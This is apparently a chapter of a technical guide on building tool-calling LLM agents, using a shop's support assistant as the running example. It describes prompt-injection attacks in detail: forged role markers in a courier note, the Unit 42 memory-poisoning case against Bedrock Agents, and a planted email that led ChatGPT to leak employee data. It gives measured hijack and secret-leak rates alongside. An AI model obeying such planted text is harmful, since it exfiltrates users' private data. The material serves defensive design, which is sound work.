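*The Delegation Danger Band* (Hu and Ramachandran, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the shop's problem. Hu and Ramachandran gave small language models tasks such as adding up items by category, and varied what each model inherited from an earlier agent. Every model received the evidence needed to solve the task. The "fresh" policy added nothing else, the "curated" policy added a correct earlier conclusion, and the "full" policy added the correct conclusion and up to 32 copies of an outdated one.

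With 32 outdated copies, average accuracy across four models was 71.5% with fresh context, 73.7% with full context and 94.8% with curated context. Curated context was also more accurate than full context on two sets of questions drawn from existing benchmarks, by 10.4 and 6.8 percentage points. The 94.8% is an upper limit because the researchers chose the correct conclusion themselves. A real assistant would have to work out which information was current before writing its brief.

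The models behind this average differed widely. Compared with starting fresh, full context lowered the accuracy of a model with 1.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) by 19 points. It raised the accuracy of models with 4 and 8 billion parameters by 15 and 13 points, and curating the context added only 2 to 3 points more. Neutral filler of the same length did no such harm to the smaller model, so length wasn't the cause. When Hu and Ramachandran had the parent model write its own notes and passed them on in a fork, the 1.7-billion-parameter model again did much worse than when it started fresh.

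The larger models coped because they could compare the outdated conclusion with the correct one. When Hu and Ramachandran removed the correct conclusion and left the outdated copies, every model they tested, including the larger ones, followed the outdated conclusion in 69% to 97% of cases. This is a serious risk when a function receives only a brief or selected messages. If `assess_refund` receives the message about the missing parcel but not the one about the cracked kettle, even a capable model may give the wrong answer.

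Other experiments changed how much of its own history an agent kept, which is a related but different question. In *Less Context, Better Agents* (2026), an agent filling in expense reports fully completed 71.0% of its tasks with its whole history, 79.0% with only its last five function calls, and 91.6% with those calls plus a summary of earlier progress. Without the summary, it tended to stop too early. In *Persistent LLM Orchestration of Heterogeneous Robot Teams* (2026), replacing the full history with a summary of the current state raised the success rate of rescue missions from 83.1% to 98.1% and cut the tokens used per run from 1.16 million to 0.41 million. That system used Claude Sonnet 5.0, so problems with long histories aren't confined to very small models.

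Passing only selected parts of a conversation can also work. *Context-Agent* (2026) organised dialogues into branches by topic and gave the model only the relevant ones. GPT-4.1 scored 88.9% with this method and 86.0% with the full history, and across models the method used roughly half the tokens. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026), models often answered about as well without the assistant's earlier replies, but deleting the entire history made the answers substantially worse.

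A summary can be too short, though. *Do Personalized LLMs Need the Whole Conversation?* (2026) asked models to choose which of four replies best suited a user, based on a history of about 157,000 characters. Claude Opus 5.5 was right 54.4% of the time with the full history and 21.7% with none, no better than guessing. Compared with the full history, a 2,000-character summary lowered its accuracy by 12.8 points and an 8,000-character one by 4.4. GPT-5.6-terra scored the same with the longer summary as with the full history. The test had only 180 questions, so the 4.4-point loss could be chance, but a real loss of several points is also possible.

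These results favour a short context over a complete history only if the short context contains the current facts. The instructions in *Beyond Token Savings* (2026) required summaries of an agent's work to include the objective, progress so far, errors, decisions and remaining steps, with file paths and error messages copied exactly. The shop's summaries should copy order numbers and dates exactly too.

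### The case for sharing and the case for isolation

The best argument for full sharing is that people can't always predict which details a function will need. If a customer mentions in passing that the kettle replaced an earlier faulty one, that might change the refund decision, but a model writing a brief could easily leave it out. The larger models Hu and Ramachandran tested also did better with the full context than with no inherited context, even when the full context included many outdated notes.

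*Harness as a Language* (2026) describes a way to share the full history without putting it all in the model's input. Its agents keep their history in program variables and pass a reference to it, so the next agent can search it with code. In one run, the complete history was still available after an agent had delegated its work 65 times. The code could also search for exact text, which a built-in search tool in another system didn't easily support. This saves tokens, but the receiving agent can still read all the private data and any planted text in the history.

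The argument for isolation is that a function can't misuse or leak what it never received. *LACUNA* (2026) describes a system for writing agents as programs, in which the developer uses a function's parameters to give the inner agent only the context it should have. The inner agent is also isolated from the caller's local variables and permissions, unlike in OpenAI's SDK, where local context is shared. A short, explicit input also makes failures easier to reproduce, because a tester can run the function again without recreating the conversation.

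Full context is less likely to cause mistakes with stronger models, but a function can still leak anything it receives. Functions should therefore be isolated by default, unless they depend on the conversation itself. `assess_refund` should get a brief, the order number as ambient data, and the customer's messages about the problem verbatim, including the latest correction. `summarise_conversation()` needs the whole transcript, but not permission to send email or issue refunds.

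## Building functions whose work is done by a language model

A prompt function has to write a prompt, send it to a language model and turn the reply into something the rest of the program can use. The prompt for `summarise_conversation()` includes the whole transcript, including whatever the courier typed, so a careless design can lead the model to treat the courier's note as an instruction.

### From template to result

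Developers usually keep the fixed part of a prompt in a template, a text with named slots for the parts that change. A first version for the shop might be:

```text
You write handover notes for the shop's support staff.
Summarise the conversation below in at most {{max_words}} words.
Copy order numbers and dates exactly.

Conversation:
{{transcript}}
```

Each call then takes four steps:

1. The function collects a value for each slot. Here `transcript` comes from the dialogue context and `max_words` from the program's settings. If the model had supplied any arguments, they would usually have slots too.
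2. A template engine replaces the slots with their values, which programmers call rendering.
3. The function sends the rendered prompt to a model.
4. It parses the reply into a declared form and returns the result, or reports an error if the reply doesn't fit.

The code is short:

```python
def summarise_conversation(context):
    prompt = render(TEMPLATE, transcript=context.messages, max_words=80)
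    reply = call_model(prompt)
    return parse(reply, HandoverNote)
```

`HandoverNote` is the declared form, which could be a single piece of text or a record with several fields. Many services can force the reply to fit it using the same constrained decoding as strict mode.

The second step, rendering, is the weak point because it joins the developer's instructions and the transcript into one string. After that, only the wording and layout show where the instructions end.

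### Text that imitates a role marker

Chat systems divide a model's input into roles. System messages contain the developer's instructions, user messages contain the person's requests, and assistant messages contain the model's earlier replies. Because the model reads the input as one stream, the software puts markers between the parts. In structural role injection, an attacker puts fake markers in text that the program will insert, so that the words after them seem to come from a role with more authority. For example, an attacker could put a fake system message marker in the courier's note, followed by an instruction to the summariser to record that the shop has agreed to a refund.

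An attacker can imitate a template's own labels in the same way. *When AI Remembers Too Much*, a 2025 report from Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrates this on Amazon Bedrock Agents, which can summarise each session and add the summary to the system instructions of later ones. The standard summary template placed the conversation between a pair of tags. A travel chatbot that the team had built with Bedrock Agents read a web page that imitated those tags, which made instructions planted in the page appear to be outside the conversation. The summariser copied the instructions into its summary, and in a later session the chatbot followed them and sent the user's conversation history to the attacker.

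Unit 42 had left Amazon's optional Guardrails switched off and doesn't consider the result a flaw in Bedrock itself. Amazon believed that switching on Guardrails with the policy against prompt attacks gives effective protection.

### How Semantic Kernel protects its parser

Semantic Kernel, a Microsoft library for building AI applications, lets a developer write several messages in one template, each between XML-style tags. After the template is rendered with its inserted values, a parser reads the tags and creates the separate messages. An attacker used to be able to put tags in an inserted value that closed the user message and opened a system message, and the parser would create a real system message from the attacker's text.

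Microsoft's *Protecting against Prompt Injection Attacks in Chat Prompts* (2024) describes the fix. The library now treats inserted values as unsafe by default, whether they come from a variable or another function's result, and encodes them as HTML. This turns `<` into `&lt;`, so the parser no longer recognises a forged tag. Once the parser has separated the messages, the library decodes the text, so the model receives the forged tag in its original characters, but inside the user message where the developer inserted the value.

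Developers can turn off the encoding for content they trust, such as a system message they wrote themselves and insert with its tags. The setting is `AllowDangerouslySetContent`, which was called `AllowUnsafeContent` in 2024. It can apply to a single variable, the function results in one template, or everything inserted into any template. A shop should never use it for a raw transcript.

The automatic encoding had a gap, because it covered only strings. If a program passed in an object with several properties, or a list, the library inserted the contents without encoding them. Microsoft's *Encoding Changes for Template Arguments in Semantic Kernel* (2025) announced in August 2025 that the library would instead stop with an error. To pass an order record to a template, the shop now has to encode each property itself and then switch off the automatic encoding for that variable:

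```csharp
var arguments = new KernelArguments()
{
    { "order", new
        {
            status = HttpUtility.HtmlEncode(order.Status),
            courierNote = HttpUtility.HtmlEncode(order.CourierNote),
        }
    }
};

// In the template's configuration:
InputVariables = new()
{
    new() { Name = "order", AllowDangerouslySetContent = true },
}
```

This makes code harder to review. The setting with "dangerously" in its name now appears in both correct and careless code, so a reviewer has to check every property. If a colleague later adds a `giftMessage` and forgets to encode it, the library won't raise an error, because the developer has marked the whole object as trusted.

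Microsoft (2026) describes its Agent Framework as the successor to Semantic Kernel. According to *Microsoft Ships Agent Framework 1.0*, a trade press report, Semantic Kernel still gets security patches and bug fixes but no new features, so these rules matter mostly to people who maintain existing applications.

### What HTML escaping does to role markers

Some programs send the rendered prompt to the model as a single message without parsing it. Escaping could still help there by damaging the forged markers, but only if they contain characters that HTML escaping replaces. In *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts*, Rashidi tested this in June 2026 with Handlebars, a widely used template engine. Handlebars escapes a value inserted into a slot with two braces, such as `{{document}}`, but inserts it unchanged if the slot has three.

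Rashidi first checked which markers survive escaping, which doesn't require a model. The test covered seven families of prompt, one of them a control with no markers:

| Family | What its markers are made of | Marker types that survive |
|---|---|---|
| Markdown | Headings that start with hash signs | 2 of 2 |
| Speaker labels | A speaker's name and a colon | 2 of 2 |
| Llama 2 | Square brackets and angle brackets | 2 of 6 |
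| ChatML | Angle brackets | 0 of 2 |
| Llama 3 | Angle brackets | 0 of 3 |
| XML | Angle brackets | 0 of 4 |
| Plain control | No markers | – |

Handlebars escapes angle brackets, quotation marks and a few other characters, but not square brackets, colons or hash signs. Escaping therefore did not change the attacks in the first two families.

The second part of the study used real models. Rashidi wrote 16 scenarios, such as summarising a document or sorting email. Each prompt contained a secret the model was not to reveal, an ordinary task and one slot the attacker controlled. The attacker's goal was either to make the model drop its task and print a chosen code word ("hijack") or to make it reveal the secret. Rashidi tried every combination of family, slot type, goal and scenario three times on each of four models. Rashidi also ran 384 trials without an attack, and none of them produced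 the code word or the secret. In total, the 5,760 trials cost $1.63.

| Model | Hijack, unescaped | Hijack, escaped | Secret revealed, unescaped | Secret revealed, escaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 97% | 91% | 33% | 29% |
| GPT-4o mini | 68% | 54% | 13% | 13% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 96% | 94% | 35% | 29% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Each percentage comes from 336 trials. Escaping clearly reduced hijacking for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini, but the other differences are small enough to be due to chance. The choice of model mattered far more than escaping. Newer models weren't always safer, since GPT-4.1 mini was easier to hijack than the older GPT-4o mini.

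On GPT-4o mini, escaping reduced hijacks for some marker formats but not others. The success rate fell from 56% to 12% for Llama 3 markers, from 33% to 0% for Llama 2 and from 94% to 75% for XML, but stayed at 100% for speaker labels and 88% for Markdown. The control, an instruction with no markers, succeeded in 88% of trials without escaping and 90% with it. It worked more often than a forged ChatML turn, which succeeded in only 15% of unescaped trials.

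These figures don't predict how a current flagship model would behave. All four models are small or older, and each family's result for a given model, goal and slot type rests on 48 trials built from the same 16 scenarios. Rashidi also flattened each prompt into one user message, so the developer's instructions and the attacker's text had the same formal status. An application that sends a real system message has better protection to begin with. But Rashidi expects unescaped slots to be riskier on locally run models whose software converts marker text into real control signals.

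### Why a protected parser doesn't protect the model

Escaping works for a parser because a parser follows fixed rules. If no character in the courier's note can open a tag, the note can't create a message. A language model has no such rules, so the note may still influence it. Semantic Kernel's method also loses the partial benefit that Rashidi measured, because it restores the original characters before the model reads them. In Rashidi's escaped trials, the model received the damaged markers.

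Sending separate messages is a stronger measure. Providers mark the boundaries between messages with special tokens, which inserted text can't produce because the software converts any typed marker into ordinary text. But *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) found that imitation markers in an unescaped tool result could still fool every model tested, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4, even though the real messages were separated by role.

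One reason is that the role a model assigns to text, such as user message or tool output, depends partly on the text's style. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained simple classifiers to detect this role from a model's internal activity. Text written like a user's message registered mostly as user text, even when it was labeled as tool output. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where this confusion was weakest to 70% where it was strongest. A filter that deleted every marker from the courier's note would therefore leave a sentence that sounds like a request from the customer.

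### A safer construction

A safer `summarise_conversation()` keeps its instructions in a system message with no slots for outside text, sends the transcript separately as data, and accepts only a narrow form of reply:

```python
def summarise_conversation(context):
    reply = call_model(
        instructions=INSTRUCTIONS,      # fixed text
        data=json.dumps({"source": "support chat",
                         "transcript": context.messages}),
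        output_schema=HANDOVER_NOTE,
        tools=[],
    )
    return parse(reply, HandoverNote)
```

The inner model can't call any functions because its `tools` list is empty. `json.dumps` writes the transcript as JSON, which puts a backslash before any quotation mark in the text, so a courier who types a quotation mark can't end the string early and continue outside it. This is escaping again, but JSON has clear rules for every character the courier could type.

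Providers disagree about which message should carry the data. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* warns developers not to put untrusted values in developer messages, which carry the developer's instructions, because these take precedence over user messages. It recommends user messages instead. In its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) adds that text in JSON, XML, YAML or quotation marks has no authority by default, whichever message it appears in. Developers should prefer OpenAI's special block for untrusted text where it is available.

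Anthropic's *Mitigate jailbreaks and prompt injections* tells developers to put third-party content only in tool results, never in system prompts or plain user text, because Anthropic trains Claude to be sceptical of instructions in tool results. It also recommends formatting the content as JSON and labelling its source. The shop could follow this advice by having the inner model fetch the transcript through a single read-only function, which would require another model pass. An application that supports both providers may therefore need two versions of this code.

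Anthropic doesn't follow its own rule in every example. Its prompt for detecting injections puts a tool's output between two tags in a user message. But the detector can only reply true or false, so an attacker who fooled it could cause a wrong verdict but couldn't make it output a new instruction.

### How much a narrow output helps

In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025), Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues built whole agents on this principle. One model reads the untrusted text and passes its findings to a second model, which never sees the text. Only the second model can act. The findings may contain only whole numbers, decimal numbers, true-or-false values and choices from a fixed list, none of which can hold a sentence.

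| Agent | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, defended | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 31.7% | 0% | 21.8% | 22.4% |
| Calendar scheduling | 63.0% | 0% | 90.0% | 91.0% |
| Software bug fixing | 98.9% | 0% | 68.3% | 45.0% |

The first two agents lost nothing because a review score or a time slot fits easily into these types. The bug-fixing agent failed more often because bug reports explain problems in prose, but the second model received only a category and a list of places in the code. Working out which fields that agent needed also took considerable testing.

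A handover note needs prose too, so the shop can't restrict its whole output to such types. It can separate the parts that a model will read from the parts that only a person will read:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "issue": {
      "type": "string",
      "enum": ["delivery", "damage", "refund", "other"]
    },
    "awaiting_reply": { "type": "boolean" },
    "summary": { "type": "string" }
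  },
  "required": ["issue", "awaiting_reply", "summary"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The orchestrator would return `issue` and `awaiting_reply` to the main assistant and save `summary` for the colleague who takes over. An instruction in the summary then never reaches the model that can send email. Similarly, in Jacob and colleagues' calendar agent, the program could copy a meeting's description into the calendar, but the model that chose the actions couldn't read it.

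As with strict mode, a value that fits the schema can still be wrong. A misleading note from a courier could lead the inner model to choose `delivery` when the customer had complained about damage. Jacob and colleagues treat such deception as a separate problem from prompt injection and don't claim to prevent it.

Planted text can also change the summary's prose. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) recommends similarly separating the model that has tools from the one that reads untrusted data, but acknowledges that planted text can still change the content of an email the system sends. In the shop's case, the colleague might read a false claim that a refund had been agreed and pay it. The program can reduce this risk by taking the order number and refund status from the database and showing the customer's original messages beside the summary.

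The hardest case is a summary that a model has to read, such as one that replaces the earlier part of a conversation that has grown too long. That summary has to be free text, so it can pass on a planted instruction, as happened in the travel chatbot. The orchestrator should at least keep the summary out of the system message and label it as untrusted. OpenAI acknowledges that structured outputs and isolation greatly reduce the risk from arbitrary text but don't remove it, so the orchestrator still has to check any call the assistant proposes after reading the summary.

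## Executing the call and returning its result

The orchestrator checks a proposed call in its dispatcher, the code that receives a function call from the model, runs the matching function and returns the result. A dispatcher for the shop could look like this:

```python
FUNCTIONS = {"get_order": get_order,
             "send_email": send_email,
             "summarise_conversation": summarise_conversation}

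def dispatch(call, customer):
    try:
        args = parse_json(call.arguments)            # 1. parse
        function = look_up(FUNCTIONS, call.name)     # 2. look up
        check_schema(function, args)                 # 3. validate
        check_allowed(customer, function, args)      # 4. authorise
        output = run(function, args, timeout=20)     # 5. execute
    except CallError as problem:
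        output = {"error": problem.message}
    return {"type": "function_call_output",
            "call_id": call.call_id,                 # 6. attach
            "output": to_json(output)}

results = [dispatch(call, customer) for call in reply.calls]
conversation += reply.items + results
reply = call_model(conversation)                     # 7. send back
```

Each step can fail in its own way:

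| Step | What the dispatcher does | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Parse | Turns the string of arguments into values | The model reached its output limit halfway through the JSON |
| Look up | Finds the function's name in a fixed table | The model asked for `cancel_order`, which doesn't exist |
| Validate | Compares the arguments with the schema | The order number is `1042`, without its letter |
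| Authorise | Decides whether this customer may make this call | The order belongs to somebody else |
| Execute | Runs the function with a time limit | The database doesn't answer |
| Attach | Copies the call's identifier onto the result | A bug swaps two results, so the customer hears about the wrong parcel |
| Send back | Adds the model's reply and the results to the conversation | The program leaves out part of the model's reply |

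If any of the first five steps fails, the program sends the model an error message as the result of its call instead of crashing. The model can then correct the call or explain the problem to the customer. Reasoning models produce intermediate reasoning before they answer. For the last step, OpenAI requires developers to send those reasoning items back with the function's output, so the code adds all of `reply.items` to the conversation.

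Other providers use the same steps with different field names. In Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, the model's call has an `id`, a `name` and an `input`, which is an object instead of a string. The result repeats the `id` as `tool_use_id` and can set `is_error` to true.

### Looking up the name and checking the arguments

The dispatcher needs a fixed table because the model supplies the function name. If the program searched all its code for a match, the model could call any function there, including an account-deletion function that the developer never meant to expose. The US National Security Agency's guidance *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) describes a similar weakness in orchestrators that automatically search public registries or local modules for tools. Attackers exploited it by giving their own code the name of a legitimate tool.

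If two connected servers both offer `search`, each function needs its own entry, with a prefix to tell them apart. The developer should choose the prefix, since Model Context Protocol advises against relying on the name a server reports for itself because two servers can report the same one.

Strict mode makes schema errors rare, but a schema seldom covers everything that could be wrong with an argument. The NSA recommends also checking for out-of-range values and excessive size. Validation comes before authorisation because the permission check has to read the arguments, which it can do reliably only after their form has been checked.

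### Parallel calls

If a customer asks about two parcels, the model may propose two `get_order` calls in one reply. The orchestrator can run both at once and use the identifiers to match each result to its call, whichever finishes first. Anthropic's *Parallel tool use* tells developers to treat such calls as unordered and to return all their results in one message.

Claude normally waits for a call's result before proposing another call that depends on it, but it occasionally proposes both calls together, such as one to create a file and one to update it. Anthropic advises developers to run every call anyway. If the update fails because the file doesn't exist yet, the orchestrator returns the ordinary error message, and Claude proposes the update again once the file exists.

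This works only when the dependent call fails visibly. Suppose the model proposes `submit_refund()` together with an email telling the customer the refund is on its way. If the refund fails, the email still goes out and can't be recalled. The shop could avoid this by having the refund function send the confirmation. Alternatively, its dispatcher could run state-changing calls one at a time, stop at the first failure, and return "not run, because the refund failed" for the rest.

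Developers can also turn off parallel calls. Setting OpenAI's `parallel_tool_calls` to false limits the model to one call per reply, and Anthropic offers `disable_parallel_tool_use`. Each further call then requires another pass through the model, even for harmless lookups.

### Retries and duplicate emails

Suppose the email function runs on another company's server. The server sends the email, but the connection drops before its response arrives. To the orchestrator, this looks the same as a request that never reached the server. The customer may get two emails if the orchestrator tries again, or none if it doesn't.

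When a response stream breaks, the current version of the Model Context Protocol requires the client, the part of the orchestrator that talks to the server, to send the request again under a new identifier, so the server can't use request identifiers to recognise the second attempt. According to the protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026), the server must treat the closed stream as a cancellation and should stop work as soon as practical, but that doesn't help if the email has already been sent.

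The problem affects only operations that aren't idempotent. An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect, as with looking up an order. The NSA points out that the protocol doesn't directly enforce idempotency and that implementers may overlook it.

The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a label that stays the same across every attempt at one action. The function keeps a record of the keys it has seen:

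```python
def send_email(recipient, body, key):
    if not outbox.claim(key):        # an earlier attempt used this key
        return outbox.result(key)
    result = deliver(recipient, body)
    outbox.save(key, result)
    return result
```

`claim` stores the key and reports whether it was new. It must do both in one indivisible step because two attempts may arrive together. If the program crashes after claiming the key but before saving the result, the next attempt will find a key without a result. The function then can't determine whether the email was sent, so it should report that uncertainty instead of sending again. An email provider that accepts such keys can make it safe to retry.

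The orchestrator should create the idempotency key, for instance from the conversation's number and the `call_id`, because a model might generate a new value for each attempt. The protocol's core specification doesn't reserve a field for the key, so the orchestrator and the server have to agree on where to put it.

But a key based on the `call_id` doesn't prevent every duplicate. If the model receives a "timed out" error and proposes the email again, the new call has a new `call_id` and therefore a new key. For emails that should be sent only once, the shop can build the key from the event itself, such as "refund confirmation for order A1042". For other emails, the error message should state that the first one may have arrived.

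### Choosing a format for the result

OpenAI largely lets developers choose the format of a result, which is normally a string containing plain text, JSON or an error code. Plain text suits a short answer that only the model needs to read, such as "Email sent to the customer."

Structured output is better when a program also has to read the result. Under the Model Context Protocol, a function can declare an output schema alongside its input schema. The server must then return data that fits the output schema, and the client should check that it does. The server should also include the same data as text, for clients that don't support the structured field. The server's code produces the data, so this feature is unrelated to constrained decoding, which is sometimes also called structured output.

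A large result may be better returned as a reference. Suppose a business customer asks for an export of 2,000 past orders, each taking 50 tokens. Returning them all would add 100,000 tokens to the conversation, and the orchestrator would send them to the model again with every later request. The function can instead return a resource link with the file's address, name and description. The orchestrator can offer the file to the customer as a download, or a second function can search it for the few rows the model needs. Whichever program opens the link still has to check who is asking.

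Results can also contain images, audio and embedded files. Each item can carry an annotation that marks it as meant for the user, the assistant or both. The orchestrator has to act on the annotation, which doesn't by itself keep an item out of the model's input.

### Errors that help the model recover

If the 3D design program's `move_object` function returns only "operation failed", the model has no explanation of what went wrong and may repeat the same call. A message such as "No object is selected. Call `select_object` first" gives both the cause and the next step. Anthropic asks developers to write instructive error messages instead of generic ones.

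The Model Context Protocol separates errors that a model can probably fix from those it probably can't. A protocol error means something is wrong with the request itself, such as an unknown function name, and the client can choose whether to show it to the model. An execution error comes back as an ordinary result with `isError` set to true, and the client should pass it to the model. In the specification's example, a server rejects a departure date because it isn't in the future, and includes today's date so that the model can choose a valid one.

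For the shop, a good response to a mistyped order number would be "This account has no order A1024. Ask the customer to check the number." The function should use the same wording when the order exists but belongs to another customer. Otherwise, people could use the assistant to find out which order numbers are real.

The orchestrator should also limit how many times the model can retry a call. According to Anthropic, Claude retries an invalid call two or three times with corrections before apologising to the user. Other models may behave differently, and each attempt requires another pass through the model.

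### A call in the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol uses JSON-RPC, a simple convention in which a request names a method and its parameters, and the response repeats the request's identifier. To run a function, the client sends a `tools/call` request:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 31,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "get_order",
    "arguments": { "order_id": "A1042" }
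  }
}
```

The server answers:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 31,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "content": [
      { "type": "text", "text": "{\"status\": \"shipped\"}" }
    ],
    "structuredContent": { "status": "shipped" },
    "isError": false
  }
}
```

This exchange happens in the dispatcher's "execute" step. The number 31 links the client's request to the server's response and never reaches the model. The orchestrator copies the response's content into a result labelled with the identifier of the model's own call, such as `call_7`.

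The server may need input from the user before it can finish, such as confirmation of a refund. In that case `resultType` is `input_required`, and the result contains the server's questions. The client collects the answers and sends them with the original call under a new `id`. If the server supplied a piece of text called `requestState` with its questions, the client returns that too, and the server can use it to continue from where it stopped.

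### The revision of 28 July 2026

The 2026-07-28 version of the protocol changed how a server relates one call to the next. Under the previous version, a client calling a remote server began with a handshake to exchange version numbers and capabilities. The server could then issue a session identifier, which the client attached to every later request. According to a post on the release candidate by Model Context Protocol (2026), this tied the client to one copy of the server. A company running many copies behind a load balancer, a program that distributes requests among them, had to send each client back to the same copy or give all the copies a shared store of sessions.

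The new version removes both the handshake and the session. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) defines the result as a stateless protocol, in which each request contains all the information needed to process it. A server may not infer anything from earlier requests, even on the same connection. The `get_order` request now needs these headers:

```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Authorization: Bearer 7f3c...
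Mcp-Name: get_order
Mcp-Method: tools/call
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
```

It also needs a `_meta` block in its parameters, which the shorter example above left out:

```json
"_meta": {
  "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
  "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {}
}
```

The headers repeat part of the body so that a gateway, a program that screens traffic on its way to the server, can act on the function's name without reading the whole message. Without a check that they match, a gateway might approve a request whose header names `get_order` while the server runs the `submit_refund` named in the body. Model Context Protocol therefore requires servers to reject any request whose headers don't match the body.

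### Carrying state in handles

Some tasks still need the server to remember something between calls. If a customer wants to return several items, the server has to know which items belong to the same return. According to the release announcement by Model Context Protocol (2026), the server should create a handle, an identifier for the stored data, and have the model pass it back as an argument. The shop's server could offer three functions:

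- `start_return()` creates an empty return and gives back a handle, such as `ret_q7x2m9`.
- `add_return_item(return_id, item)` adds an item to it.
- `submit_return(return_id)` completes it.

The protocol treats the handle as an ordinary string. The server keeps the list of items in a database under that string, so any copy of the server can process the next call.

Alexander (2026) argues in *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles*, the proposal behind this change, that sessions were never a dependable place to keep such data because applications kept sessions for different lengths of time. ChatGPT started a new session for every function call, so a basket stored in the session disappeared before the model could add anything to it. Most desktop applications kept one session from launch until exit, so separate conversations shared a basket.

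Handles also let a model keep several pieces of state and share them selectively. In Alexander's example, several agents shopping for one order need to share a basket but use separate browsers. A session would force them to share both or neither. With handles, the main agent gives them all the same basket identifier, and each agent opens its own browser.

Removing sessions also saves requests. Previously, a server could offer different functions in different sessions, so each new agent had to request the list again. With 20 agents and five servers, that would take 100 requests. Now the list can depend on the caller's credentials but not on the connection, so agents with the same credentials can share five stored lists, one from each server.

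Few servers had to change much. Alexander reports that in an automated survey of 1,000 open-source servers, 90% did not use the session identifier in their own code, and only 2.5% stored application data under it.

The main drawback is that the model must copy the handle correctly and keep it available. An orchestrator that summarises a long conversation may drop the handle. Alexander replies that models already carry file paths and web addresses reliably, and that a careless summary could just as easily drop the contents of a session's basket. The second reply isn't quite convincing, because a server with a working session could still find the basket. To recover from a lost handle, the server needs a function that lists the customer's open returns, which Alexander suggests as an option.

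A developer can avoid some of the copying. If the shop allows only one open return per conversation, the orchestrator can store the handle, remove `return_id` from the schema it shows the model, and fill in the value itself. The handle then becomes ambient data, like the order number in the refund function, but the model can no longer work with two returns at once.

Handles also aren't removed automatically. Kearns (2026), in *MCP in production*, notes that each one needs an owner, a lifetime and a means of removal. Alexander answers that sessions rarely ended at a useful moment, so servers already relied on time limits. The description of `start_return` should state the limit, for example that returns expire after 24 hours without activity, because the model can read it there. A call with an expired handle should produce an error that mentions the expiry, so the model can start a new return.

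### Why the server must check who owns a handle

A handle is easy to leak. It appears in the conversation, so it can end up in chat logs, in text that a customer copies elsewhere or in a brief for another agent. If the server accepts it from anybody, one customer could change another's return. Model Context Protocol therefore advises servers that require a login to treat a handle as a name, and to check on every call that the caller may use it:

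```python
def add_return_item(caller, return_id, item):
    record = returns.get(return_id)
    if record is None or record.owner != caller:
        raise CallError("This account has no open return with that ID. "
                        "Call start_return to begin one.")
    record.items.append(item)
```

Alexander compares this to a Google document, whose address may be in many people's browser histories but which only people with permission can open. Session identifiers needed the same check, but the protocol's Python library directed requests by session identifier alone, so anyone with a valid login and a leaked identifier could take over another user's session.

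`caller` has to come from the credentials sent with the request. The client can report its name and version in `_meta`, but the Model Context Protocol warns servers not to rely on these for security, because nobody verifies them.

The credentials must also identify the right person. If the shop's assistant logs in to the returns server with one account for the whole company, the server will record the shop as the owner of every return, and the check will pass for any customer. To prevent this, the shop needs separate credentials for each customer, or its orchestrator has to track which customer each handle belongs to.

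A server without logins can't verify who is calling, so anyone who holds a handle can use it until it expires. For such servers, Alexander recommends giving handles a limited lifetime and at least 128 bits of secure randomness, which makes them impractical to guess.

### The result as untrusted input

A result can pass all these checks and still be dangerous. The output schema for `get_order` requires `courier_note` to be a string, so a note containing a planted instruction can pass. Once the orchestrator adds the result to the conversation, the model reads the note along with the rest of the conversation. The NSA recommends treating every tool's output as untrusted input to the next step, even if the tool has passed a review.

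Error messages can also carry malicious instructions. An error such as "Call `select_object` first" helps only if the model follows it, but a hostile server could return an error that tells the model to email the customer's details somewhere. If the orchestrator told the model to ignore all instructions in results, the model would ignore the useful errors too, so the orchestrator has to check the next call the model proposes.

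## How untrusted text reaches the arguments and what it can do there

Before the support assistant proposes a `send_email` call, its model reads the developer's instructions, every function declaration, the customer's messages and the results of earlier calls. It reads all of this as one stream, so an attacker who controls any part of it can try to set an argument in the call.

### Five routes into a call

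The most direct route is the customer's own message. A customer can claim that a refund never arrived, or type in somebody else's order number. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares the assistant to a human support worker, whom some customers will try to mislead or threaten. Companies don't rely on the worker's judgement alone, so their software limits how much the worker can refund. An honest customer can also bring in hostile text by pasting a fake courier email.

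An attacker can also plant text in web pages and emails, without involving the customer. The text may be invisible to people, such as white text on a white background, or visible but harmless-looking. OpenAI describes an email attack on ChatGPT that outside researchers reported in 2025. The email read like an ordinary follow-up about a company restructuring. It stated that the recipient's assistant had full authorisation to process employee records, and told the assistant to find an employee's name and address in the inbox and submit them to an online service. When a user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails, the attack worked 50% of the time in testing.

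The call's destination came from that email, and its contents came from the user's private mailbox. OpenAI reports that filters which classify incoming text as malicious or normal usually miss such attacks, because recognising one is as hard as recognising a lie, often without the necessary context. Gavish (2026) notes in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that an attack may succeed without direct input from the user.

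Models currently resist direct attacks by customers better than attacks through planted text. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that in OpenAI's August 2026 tests, about 0.05% of direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded, compared with 3.77% of indirect ones. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different attacks, and OpenAI has since released stronger models.

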